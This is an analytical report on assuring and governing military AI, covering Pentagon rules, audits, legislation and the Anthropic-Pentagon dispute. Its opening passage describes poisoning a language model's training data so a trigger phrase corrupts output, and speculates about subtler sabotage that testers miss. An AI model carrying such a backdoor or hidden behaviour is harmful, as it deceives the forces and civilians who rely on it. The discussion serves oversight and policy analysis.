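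Limiting a model to a defined use does not remove the weaknesses it comes with. Developers train these models largely on public internet data, where an enemy can plant material. Wood and colleagues cite research in which 250 poisoned examples were enough to compromise a model. In that experiment, a trigger phrase made the model write nonsense. Making a model overlook one type of launcher would probably be harder, but testers would be less likely to notice that kind of sabotage. Khlaaf and Myers West add that commercial and military versions are not properly separated, so a weakness in one can expose the other. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

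### Rules for proportionality

Programmers must write a proportionality rule before the attack, but whether an attack is proportionate depends on the military gain and civilian harm that the commander expects at the time. A fixed formula will therefore allow some unlawful attacks or forbid some lawful ones. GC REAIM accepts this and wants people to keep making proportionality assessments.

Arkin's table treats targets of importance 3 and 4 identically, and its limits were invented for the demonstration. An armed force could choose better numbers, but it would still make the judgement before anyone knew about the taxi.

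Other legal rules are easier to program. Software can block any attack on a listed hospital, or any attack whose expected death toll exceeds a ceiling unless a senior officer approves it. Such rules may block a few lawful attacks, which is tolerable. It is important that the code is used only to forbid attacks. A person must still decide whether an attack below the ceiling is proportionate, and commanders have to prevent staff from treating the ceiling as an allowance.

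### Where a guarantee is possible

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe a case in which design does give a guarantee, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Engineers have already calculated the best advice for each situation, but the table for a full-scale system takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and a current flight computer may have half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can store the advice in much less space, but it gets some of it wrong.

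The researchers use simplified public versions of the system. They run the network on every situation in the table and put each wrong answer, with its correction, in a small second table. In flight, the computer checks the second table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The network alone gets at least 97 per cent of the situations right, and the corrections bring that to 100 per cent. The combined system shrinks the table for turning left or right almost a thousandfold, and the one for climbing or descending more than tenfold.

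The guarantee covers only the points in the table, but real aircraft also fly between them. The version for turns assumes that both aircraft fly at fixed speeds, and full-scale systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations. More importantly, the method works only because the engineers know the correct answer to every question in advance. No table lists the correct label for every building an army might see, in all weather and under any camouflage.

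This supports the view that engineers can assure the safety of narrow systems in bounded settings. Navigation, collision avoidance and the lock on a weapon's release are good candidates, but recognising an enemy who is trying to avoid recognition is not.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of military AI argue that the alternatives to an imperfect system are usually imperfect too. Armies without AI rely on older weapons and tired people, who make mistakes, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If software would make fewer such mistakes, they argue, refusing to use it leads to more deaths.

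Khlaaf and Myers West argue against judging AI by human performance, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways and safety engineering is concerned with harm, regardless of who or what the machine replaces. This goes too far, because if an army will attack a warehouse anyway, the method that endangers fewer civilians is better. But they are right that averages can mislead. Ten tired analysts will probably make different mistakes, while one faulty model can repeat the same mistake across a thousand targets in a day. Armed forces have not published the error rates needed to compare AI with human analysts.

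Wood and colleagues point out that an objection to one kind of AI often does not apply to another. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER, which searches the department's huge collection of policies, illustrates this. It mainly finds documents and writes little text of its own, so it avoids many of the usual worries about language models. The same is true of defenders' arguments, because a proof about collision avoidance does not make a target recogniser any safer. Like the critics, Wood and colleagues also say that the system alone is rarely enough to judge whether its use is permissible, and that context usually matters more.

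### Institutions and context

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that whether AI succeeds depends mainly on conditions outside the machine. Commercial AI works well because companies have plentiful data, frequent repetition and enforceable laws, all of which are much scarcer in war. Armies that automate therefore need more people and procedures around the machine, and this added complexity can become unmanageable.

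The article cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the US "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software realistically before its first use, and that the enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of an attack. Ordinary military software becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, sometimes flying to a ship by helicopter to do so, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

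A long campaign leaves time to repair targeting software, but the organisation still has to make the repairs. In Minab, the analyst's reported note about the school never reached the main database. Connecting the two systems would have improved the design, but someone would still have had to act on the note. For decision support, institutions probably matter more than any software feature. Design matters more for a weapon in its last seconds of flight, when no institution can intervene.

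### Which measures hold up

Limits on place, time, target type and weapon release hold up best against the objections, provided they run separately from the learned model, they can block an attack but not start one, and engineers have tested them for the particular use. They work best where few civilians are present, such as at sea. An abort function is worth having if the weapon also calls off the attack when it loses contact, except in urgent defence.

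No-strike lists and casualty ceilings are useful as long as the data behind them are current. Records and incident reports are also useful, because they help people find and correct errors and do not depend on the model being right. Defeaters are worth testing with real users. They can catch an old image or a missing source, but they cannot detect that a building is mislabelled without information about what the building is. The NSF workshop report notes that this lack of ground truth limits monitoring of systems in use.

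A general-purpose model's safety report does not show that the model is fit for targeting, and a program cannot replace human judgement of proportionality.

The AI Now Institute sees the lack of evidence as a strong reason for a moratorium on military uses of AI "until and unless" rigorous evidence provides sufficient assurance. The principle is reasonable, since aircraft makers must show that a design is safe before passengers board, and people near a target have even less say in the risk.

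As a general ban, though, the proposal is far too broad. It would stop GAMECHANGER along with Lavender. It would also take terminal guidance away from Ukrainian pilots who have already chosen the target, while Russia would be unlikely to stop. Because the institute does not say how much assurance would be enough, nobody could tell when the moratorium should end. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise the AI companies for the same omission.

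A narrower pause is easier to justify. It would cover systems that propose people as targets, and general-purpose models that propose any target, until the armed force has set a maximum error rate and an independent body has seen test results that meet it. Developers could continue testing with the output hidden from staff, and so gather the evidence needed to end the pause. A country that adopted it alone might lose some speed relative to an enemy that did not. That loss seems acceptable for most planned strikes, because staff can still find and check targets by other means.

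## Do defence ministries follow their own rules?

A pause that lasts until an independent body has seen good test results works only if such a body exists and the ministry follows its own rules. The Pentagon is the best place to check, because it has published most of its AI rules and congressional auditors have examined how its staff apply them.

In February 2020 the US defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI. It should be responsible (people use judgement and answer for the result), equitable (developers try to limit unintended bias), traceable (staff can understand and audit how a system was made), reliable (it has a defined use and has passed tests for that use) and governable (people can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off). In May 2021 the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, added six tenets for putting the principles into practice.

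| Tenet | What the department should do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Set up oversight bodies and settle who answers for what |
| Warfighter trust | Train users, test systems and monitor them in real time |
| Product and acquisition life cycle | Build safeguards into design, purchase and use |
| Requirements validation | Write responsible-AI conditions into what a system must do |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with industry, universities and allies, and promote shared norms |
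| AI workforce | Recruit, train and keep people who understand the technology |

A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks, but the tenets are not very binding. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the latest audit, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). She added that the department had signalled that staff should carry them out. A programme manager who deployed the warehouse software without a plan to monitor it would be ignoring a tenet but not breaking a law.

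### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09 is firmer, because it names the people who must agree. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. A working group collects the information for these officials. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that senior reviewers were still "ultimately making the call".

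Four kinds of weapon skip both reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

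A Phalanx gun on a warship therefore needs no review, but a drone needs one if it is sent to attack any ammunition truck it can find. The distinction is sensible because few civilians are near an incoming missile.

The first exemption is the weakest. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points out that the US military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can act autonomously. The difference may be a software setting, so a developer's description of a drone can determine whether the senior reviewers see it.

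The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews if there is an "urgent military need". Outsiders have little chance of finding out how often this happens or which weapons have passed review, because the department reports both to congressional committees rather than the public.

### The turn to speed

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. In the strategy (Department of War, 2026), he describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

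Two of the orders affect testing directly. The first requires the department's digital and AI office, the CDAO, to arrange for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat meeting that deadline as a primary criterion. The second allows a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, to waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of possible "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, security approvals and contracting.

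The board's power is very broad because most of the rules on military AI are the department's own policy, not statutes. These include the ethical principles, the tenets, the test manual and Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the board could set aside the directive, which has its own waiver procedure. Hegseth did not order the board to publish what it waives.

The strategy also gives one official several conflicting jobs. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board, receives monthly progress reports on the pace-setting projects, and is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Since August 2025 this official has also supervised the CDAO, which includes the staff responsible for the tenets. Combining these jobs may speed up decisions, but the person who decides when to slow down also has projects that the department ranks by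 speed.

Hegseth explained the reasons in a speech at SpaceX that month. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the department now treats obstacles to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy adds that the department should learn by putting AI "in operators' hands, gathering feedback within days not years". The case for speed deserves a serious answer, because soldiers can die waiting for a tool as well as from using a bad one.

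But the department had earlier presented responsible AI as a way to go faster. GAO's October 2026 report notes that under the 2022 plan, trust in the systems was supposed to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. An officer who has seen a tool's error rate has less reason to hold back. The strategy measures success by how fast systems arrive, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions, and future funding depends mainly on use and effect. These measures don't include error rates, so Maven's many users would count in its favour however often it made mistakes.

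Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" in the SpaceX speech as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. The strategy bars models with "ideological tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses, a demand that led to the dispute with Anthropic. Truthfulness and legality are worthwhile requirements, but the new definition does not require that a system can be audited or switched off. Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles, but their status is uncertain because the CDAO was told to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

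### NSPM-11 and the missing revision

President Trump signed a wider order on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies, and rests on four "pillars":

- Adoption means getting the most advanced models to staff "without delay".
- Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and building it internally where those will not do.
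- Assurance means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must go through testing. No supplier may be able to switch off or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval.
- Accountability means that commanders and agency heads answer for keeping AI use within the law on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy.

The memorandum is more careful than the January strategy. Trump defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which is close to the monitoring that the 2021 tenets call for. Officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods, and a planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress. But the accountability pillar is about the rights of Americans. The memorandum makes no comparable promise to civilians abroad, and its introduction says only that AI can enable operations that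 "minimize harm to civilians". It also creates no rights enforceable in court, which is normal for such orders.

It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its attached guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI and minimum safeguards for risky ones. Trump wrote that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" and let the government become dependent on single suppliers. The second complaint is partly justified, since the Pentagon could not easily replace Claude in Maven.

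Trump also ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth warning that a rapid rewrite could shorten testing or reduce human judgement, and asked how the department would limit that risk. In late July the revision was still pending, according to Tan. No new version seems to have become public since the deadline, so the January 2023 text is still the latest available. When that text was released, an official described it as "a clarification, not a major change" to the 2012 original, according to an account published by DoD ManTech.

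### Ten projects under audit

GAO published its audit of responsible AI on 14 October 2026. It had asked ten parts of the department, including the armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

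| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do any requirements match the responsible-AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after fielding? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had done this or begun to |
| Does guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

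The six projects with identified risks, which news coverage stressed, may be the better-run ones, because somebody looked for problems and found some. The four that reported no risks are more worrying, unless they were at a very early stage, because it is hard to imagine a target recogniser or an agent with no operational risk.

The four projects with no matching requirements are a clearer failure. Testers check a system against its requirements, so if those don't include letting staff audit it or switch it off, it can pass every test without either feature. The three "don't know" answers are easier to excuse in a young project, and Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were young. Still, recording outputs is much cheaper to build in from the start than to add later.

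GAO cautions against generalising from the ten projects to the whole department, which reported 378 AI projects in February 2026 and probably has more. Ten projects would be too few even if GAO had chosen them at random, because four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

Although the survey is small, four admissions would be enough to refute any claim by the department that all its AI projects followed the tenets. Those admissions are fairly credible, because officials have little reason to make their own projects look worse. The favourable answers are weaker evidence, because a promise to monitor a system later doesn't show that monitoring takes place.

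The officials answered between June and August 2025, months before the department's leaders told staff, in Hegseth's strategy, to treat many requirements as obstacles. Their answers about how well the department followed its rules therefore cannot show whether the strategy made compliance worse.

The Responsible AI Working Council, which was meant to help such projects, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit, Air Force officials struggled in that period to learn from other parts of the department while setting up their own oversight. The Marine Corps reported that the responsible-AI tools did not work on classified networks, where much targeting takes place. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms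 in suppliers' proprietary models, which makes the "traceable" principle hard to meet even when staff are willing.

The CDAO's responsible-AI division had authority to fill ten posts, including one for an ethicist. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that it had filled three by February 2026, or one person for every 126 known projects. The individual services do most of the work on their own projects, so the division does not have to examine each one, but three people can't offer them much help. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other posts while the office was being reorganised. In April 2026, almost four years after the plan came out, 29 of its 64 pieces of work were unfinished.

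GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email but had carried out neither by 22 October. It had followed some earlier advice, building GAO's accountability framework into its 2023 AI strategy, but an earlier recommendation to define who belongs to its AI workforce was still open in 2026. Auditors are a real check because they can get answers from inside the department and publish them, but they cannot make anyone act on what they find.

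### Fewer people to run the tests

The Pentagon also has its own independent check, the test office DOT&E. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46 and ended its use of contractors. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

The cut to DOT&E's staff came as the department was buying more software that changes every few weeks and so needs more frequent testing. Some of the office's work may well have been redundant, and a smaller staff can do the job if the office picks its subjects well. Congress created DOT&E by law in 1983, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot abolish it with a waiver, but the secretary can still decide how many people work there.

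GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing partly supports Hegseth's complaint about slow procedures. GAO found that the department's test policies did not fully reflect the faster methods of leading companies. But it recommends involving testers earlier, at the design stage, which will be harder for an office with half its former staff.

### Britain and France

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It has two advantages over the American rules. Staff must follow it, whereas the US tenets are closer to strong advice. It also covers AI across the ministry, including the decision-support systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, so it would apply to the software that put the warehouse on a target list.

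JSP 936 builds on five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, limiting bias and harm, and reliability. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks, and riskier projects go to more senior people for approval. The officers, project teams and approvers all work for the ministry or run it.

Outsiders have less power. A panel of experts advises the ministry on AI ethics but cannot block a project. Parliament's defence committee can question ministers, but they can withhold secret information. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, has legal access to the ministry's records and could audit compliance with JSP 936, as GAO did with the tenets. No such audit seems to be public, so although Britain's written rule is stronger than the American one, there is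 less public evidence that anyone follows it.

France relies more on an ethics committee of 18 civilian and military members, which the armed forces ministry set up in January 2020. In April 2021 the committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under certain conditions, including that commanders keep control and the weapons comply with the law. Publishing the opinion gave the public a standard to hold the ministry to. But the committee advises the minister and does not inspect programmes, so it cannot say whether a particular drone meets its conditions. The national audit court and parliament could ask whether it does, but they would face the same difficulty over secrets.

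In all three countries, the ministry checks its own compliance day to day, and an outside body can only review it afterwards, if at all. The United States looks worst partly because its auditors have published the most.

### What Congress has required

Congress can turn a policy into a statute, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive. It passes a defence authorization act almost every year and has used these acts mainly to demand information. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports on approved and deployed autonomous weapons through 2029.

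The act for fiscal 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Basumallik and colleagues pick out several that bear on oversight:

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell Congress about each waiver of Directive 3000.09, with the reason and expected duration | 30 days after the waiver |
| 1513 | Write security rules for AI suppliers, covering risks such as poisoned data | Progress report by 16 June 2026 |
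| 1533 | Create a common framework for assessing AI models, then assess its major systems | June 2027; January 2028 |
| 1535 | Set up a committee on advanced AI, including possible human-level systems | April 2026; report by 31 January 2027 |

Section 1061 is a modest but well-designed rule. The notice it requires must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and it arrives while the waiver still matters. But Basumallik and colleagues note that nobody has to tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

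Section 1533 is more ambitious and much slower. If the department meets its 30-day target, several generations of models will have been replaced before the first assessments are due. "Major" systems are those with at least 500 users a year inside the department, so Maven easily qualifies but a powerful targeting agent used by 40 specialists would not. Congress also avoided writing into law a number that may soon be out of date, but it did so by letting the Pentagon set the performance standards that its own systems must meet.

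There was no public sign by the end of June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee on advanced AI, which was due in April. The act does not require an announcement, so the committee may exist.

The bill for fiscal 2027 would go further. In July 2026, both chambers had committee versions but still had to reconcile them, so the final text could differ a lot from either. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and stop each use of force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covered the Senate committee's vote for its version, which had much more detailed requirements. That version kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and did not deal directly with the existing waiver.

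Three days after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, S. 4697. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would make the two-stage approval in Directive 3000.09 law, with nearly the same exemptions. Supervised defensive weapons would no longer be exempt where the area they fire into includes densely populated places or essential civilian infrastructure. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

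Several of the bill's provisions respond to problems that have already come up. Uncrewed weapons that lose their radio link could not choose new targets but could continue towards one an operator had selected, as Ukraine's guided drones do. Systems would have to record how they and their operators selected a target. DOT&E would keep a central file of failures and unintended behaviour. The bill would also hold the department to the ethical principles and the 2022 plan as they stood on 1 January 2025, so a later secretary could not loosen the legal duty by redefining "responsible AI".

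Schiff's bill also has weaknesses. It would hold one "designated commander", the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. At the pace of the Iran campaign, that officer might answer for hundreds of strikes a day without having seen the files. The bill would also require a fresh review whenever a weapon's algorithms changed materially. That is right in principle but would be very hard to combine with a new model every month. DOT&E would have to set test standards, approve test plans and investigate failures across all these weapons with the 46 people it had left after the cuts, unless Congress also paid for more.

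## What do the companies that supply the AI answer for?

Schiff's bill would make a commander answer for each engagement, but private companies train the models and build the software that ranks the targets. What those companies can answer for depends on what they can still see and change once the armed forces use their products.

### From the developer to the unit

A developer such as Anthropic trains the model. An integrator such as Palantir builds it into a product, connects it to the customer's data and designs the screens. The ministry tests the product, allows it onto a classified network and decides who may use it. The unit asks the questions and acts on the answers. Claude reached US Central Command this way, as part of Palantir's Maven.

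Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing from April, states that once Claude runs on a classified network, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see how staff use it. According to the brief, Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment, and the government tests each model before using it. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the court that the company could still affect its models after delivery.

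| Who | What they can see | What they can change | Can they switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (by Anthropic's account) | Its training data and its own tests, but not the military's questions or the answers | The model before delivery | No |
| Integrator | Its own software, and any usage the customer shares | Data connections, screens and checks, with the customer's agreement | Not without government approval, under NSPM-11 |
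| Ministry | Test results, and usage records if it keeps them | Access, settings and the choice of model | Yes |
| Unit | The output and any linked sources | Its questions and its own decision | It can stop using the tool |

Nobody in this chain sees all of it, and the Minab strike shows how little a supplier may be able to learn. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web. If the company's court filing is accurate, Anthropic could find out only from the Pentagon, which has not published its inquiry. A developer in that position cannot correct a fault or warn other customers about it, but it can also benefit from not knowing, because without the records it has nothing to explain. In civil aviation, by contrast, investigators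 normally include the manufacturer in accident inquiries.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Military customers had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, among other things. Anthropic says the Pentagon raised no objection until September 2025, when officials negotiating Claude's use on GenAI.mil asked the company to allow "all lawful uses".

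Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, says Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts in January 2026. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the language. According to Anthropic, Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to take control of Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

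Amodei refused on 26 February, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) he gave a different reason for each of the two limits he wanted to keep. On weapons, he argued that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and engage targets with no human involved. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research on reliability. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

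Amodei gave no error rates. Language models give inconsistent answers in wargames, which supports his caution, but no model steered a weapon in those experiments.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said military contractors must end all commercial activity with the company. Anthropic replied that the law applied only to work on the department's own contracts. Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. The next day, the United States went to war with Iran, using Claude inside Maven.

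Hegseth's formal determination is dated 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of it, Michael emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, by 2 September. On 11 September, more than six months after the order, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's products.

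### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her finding that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. She pointed out that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

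The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its case concerned a 2018 law against sabotage and similar threats through government suppliers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also found that the department designated Anthropic a risk because the company refused contract terms, not because of its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

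The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

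Much of the argument about sabotage concerns when Anthropic could interfere with a model. Its best evidence is that it cannot do so after deployment, but Katsas was worried about the model's design, which the company controls before delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The worry has some technical basis, since developers train models to refuse tasks and testers can miss hidden behaviour, but it applies to every developer of such models. Anthropic also argues that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly. Stricter tests of each new version would address the danger more directly than a supply-risk label that followed a dispute over contract terms.

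### A supplier or an elected government?

Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and Anthropic does not ask the courts to make the Pentagon buy Claude. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about whether a supplier that sells to the military may also restrict lawful uses.

The case for the government rests on democracy and military need. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Michael called Anthropic's terms an "operational veto". If the military uses several suppliers, commanders might also have to remember different prohibitions for each model.

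One argument for letting suppliers restrict how their AI is used is that they know the product. Makers of machinery routinely state the conditions in which it is safe, and a crane's load limit does not give its maker a veto over the building site. A requirement that use be lawful is also a weak limit on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can revise or waive its own Directive 3000.09. Anthropic says that, as far as it knew, its restrictions had never obstructed an operation, and that Hegseth had never claimed to want Claude for either prohibited use. If so, the restrictions hindered the military little in practice, although officials could still object to the principle.

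Amodei's two limits should be treated differently. One depends on whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, which is a question of fact on which the developer has relevant knowledge. Such a limit should come with a test that a model could pass to have it lifted, but Amodei did not specify one. The other limit concerns how far a state may watch its citizens, a political question that Congress should answer. A company may still decline to take part, but its refusal is a poor substitute for a law because it binds only that company's product.

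On 1 May the Pentagon expanded the list of AI developers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, Kane and Chaudhry report. The longer list makes the military less dependent on one company's model, prices or principles. It also makes a company that insists on a limit easier to replace.

Anthropic's lack of access is a good defence against the charge of sabotage, but it further weakens the company's limits, because Anthropic must take the Pentagon's word that staff respect them.

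### Four usage policies

OpenAI made a different arrangement with the Pentagon and published parts of the agreement in late February 2026. The agreement allows all lawful uses but rules out mass domestic surveillance. It also bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the model would run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety checks and security-cleared staff involved.

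The weapons clause may forbid little, because Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human control of every engagement. It could forbid even less after the directive's pending revision. Cloud hosting makes it harder to put the model inside a drone, but a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send the target's position to the drone.

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In the new principles, it commits in general terms to human oversight and respect for international law. Palantir has long embraced lethal uses of its software. In a 2020 letter to investors, its chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote that the software is used to target terrorists, and that Silicon Valley's engineers know no more than others about what justice requires.

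| Company | Fully autonomous weapons | Mass domestic surveillance | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prohibited | Prohibited | The company sets the limit but cannot check it on classified networks |
| OpenAI | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Prohibited | Mostly the government, though OpenAI says it keeps its own safety checks |
| Google | No specific ban in its principles since 2025 | No specific ban in its principles since 2025 | Google, under broad principles, and the terms of each contract |
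| Palantir | Accepts lethal uses in general | Leaves such limits mainly to the law | The customer |

A company's contract with a particular customer may be stricter or looser than its public principles. Amodei said the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", so the newly approved developers have presumably accepted some version of that term.

### What a contract can require

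A contract can do more than list forbidden uses. It also settles what a supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular risks and failures, as Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out in the SIPRI report *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*. An army buying the software that watches the warehouse could include five kinds of term in the contract.

An acceptance test would make payment depend on results. The supplier would have to show, on video it had never seen and with the mix of vehicles that analysts normally see, that at least half of the truck alerts were correct. Logging terms would require the system to store the model version, the images, the score and the officer's response, and the army to keep these records for a set number of years.

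Contracts should require the supplier and the army to report incidents to each other. The supplier would tell the army about faults that other customers find, and the army would tell the supplier's cleared staff when the software may have contributed to a wrongful strike. Under such a term, Anthropic could have learned whether Claude played a part in Minab without the details becoming public.

Giving auditors access would address the US Air Force's complaint about suppliers' secrecy. Auditors with security clearance could inspect the data and algorithms on the supplier's premises to protect its trade secrets. Rules on updates would require notice of each change, a new test before use, and a way to restore the previous version. They could also set how long a supplier must keep serving the military after a contract ends, which the Pentagon and Anthropic had to work out during a dispute.

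Such terms bind only the parties that sign them. The bakers across the road could not enforce the acceptance test, and liability law determines whether they could sue the supplier. The army must also be willing to enforce the terms, which is hard when it depends on the product and wants the next version within 30 days.

### How far practice follows

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states build their legal duties and responsible-AI commitments into procurement from the moment they write requirements, because adding them later is harder. They also recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods, and that states discuss procurement in international talks on military AI so that they can learn from each other.

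Goussac and Boulanin drew on public documents, interviews with selected officials and experts, and a closed workshop. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries paid for the project. The recommendations are well reasoned, but nobody has yet shown that contracts written this way lead to fewer errors. The researchers also had difficulty establishing how states apply their commitments when they speed up procurement.

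The United States has a mixed record on holding suppliers accountable. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order is a contract term that lets the buyer do more with the product but sets no standard for how well it must work. The four projects in GAO's audit that had no responsible-AI requirements gave contract writers little to work from. Basumallik and colleagues explain that Congress requires the Pentagon to apply new security rules to AI contractors, through its purchasing regulations or similar means, and to write guidelines for evaluating the models it may buy. President Trump's June memorandum ordered a procurement review within 120 days to bring in new models faster, and it is unclear how that review fits with Congress's requirements.

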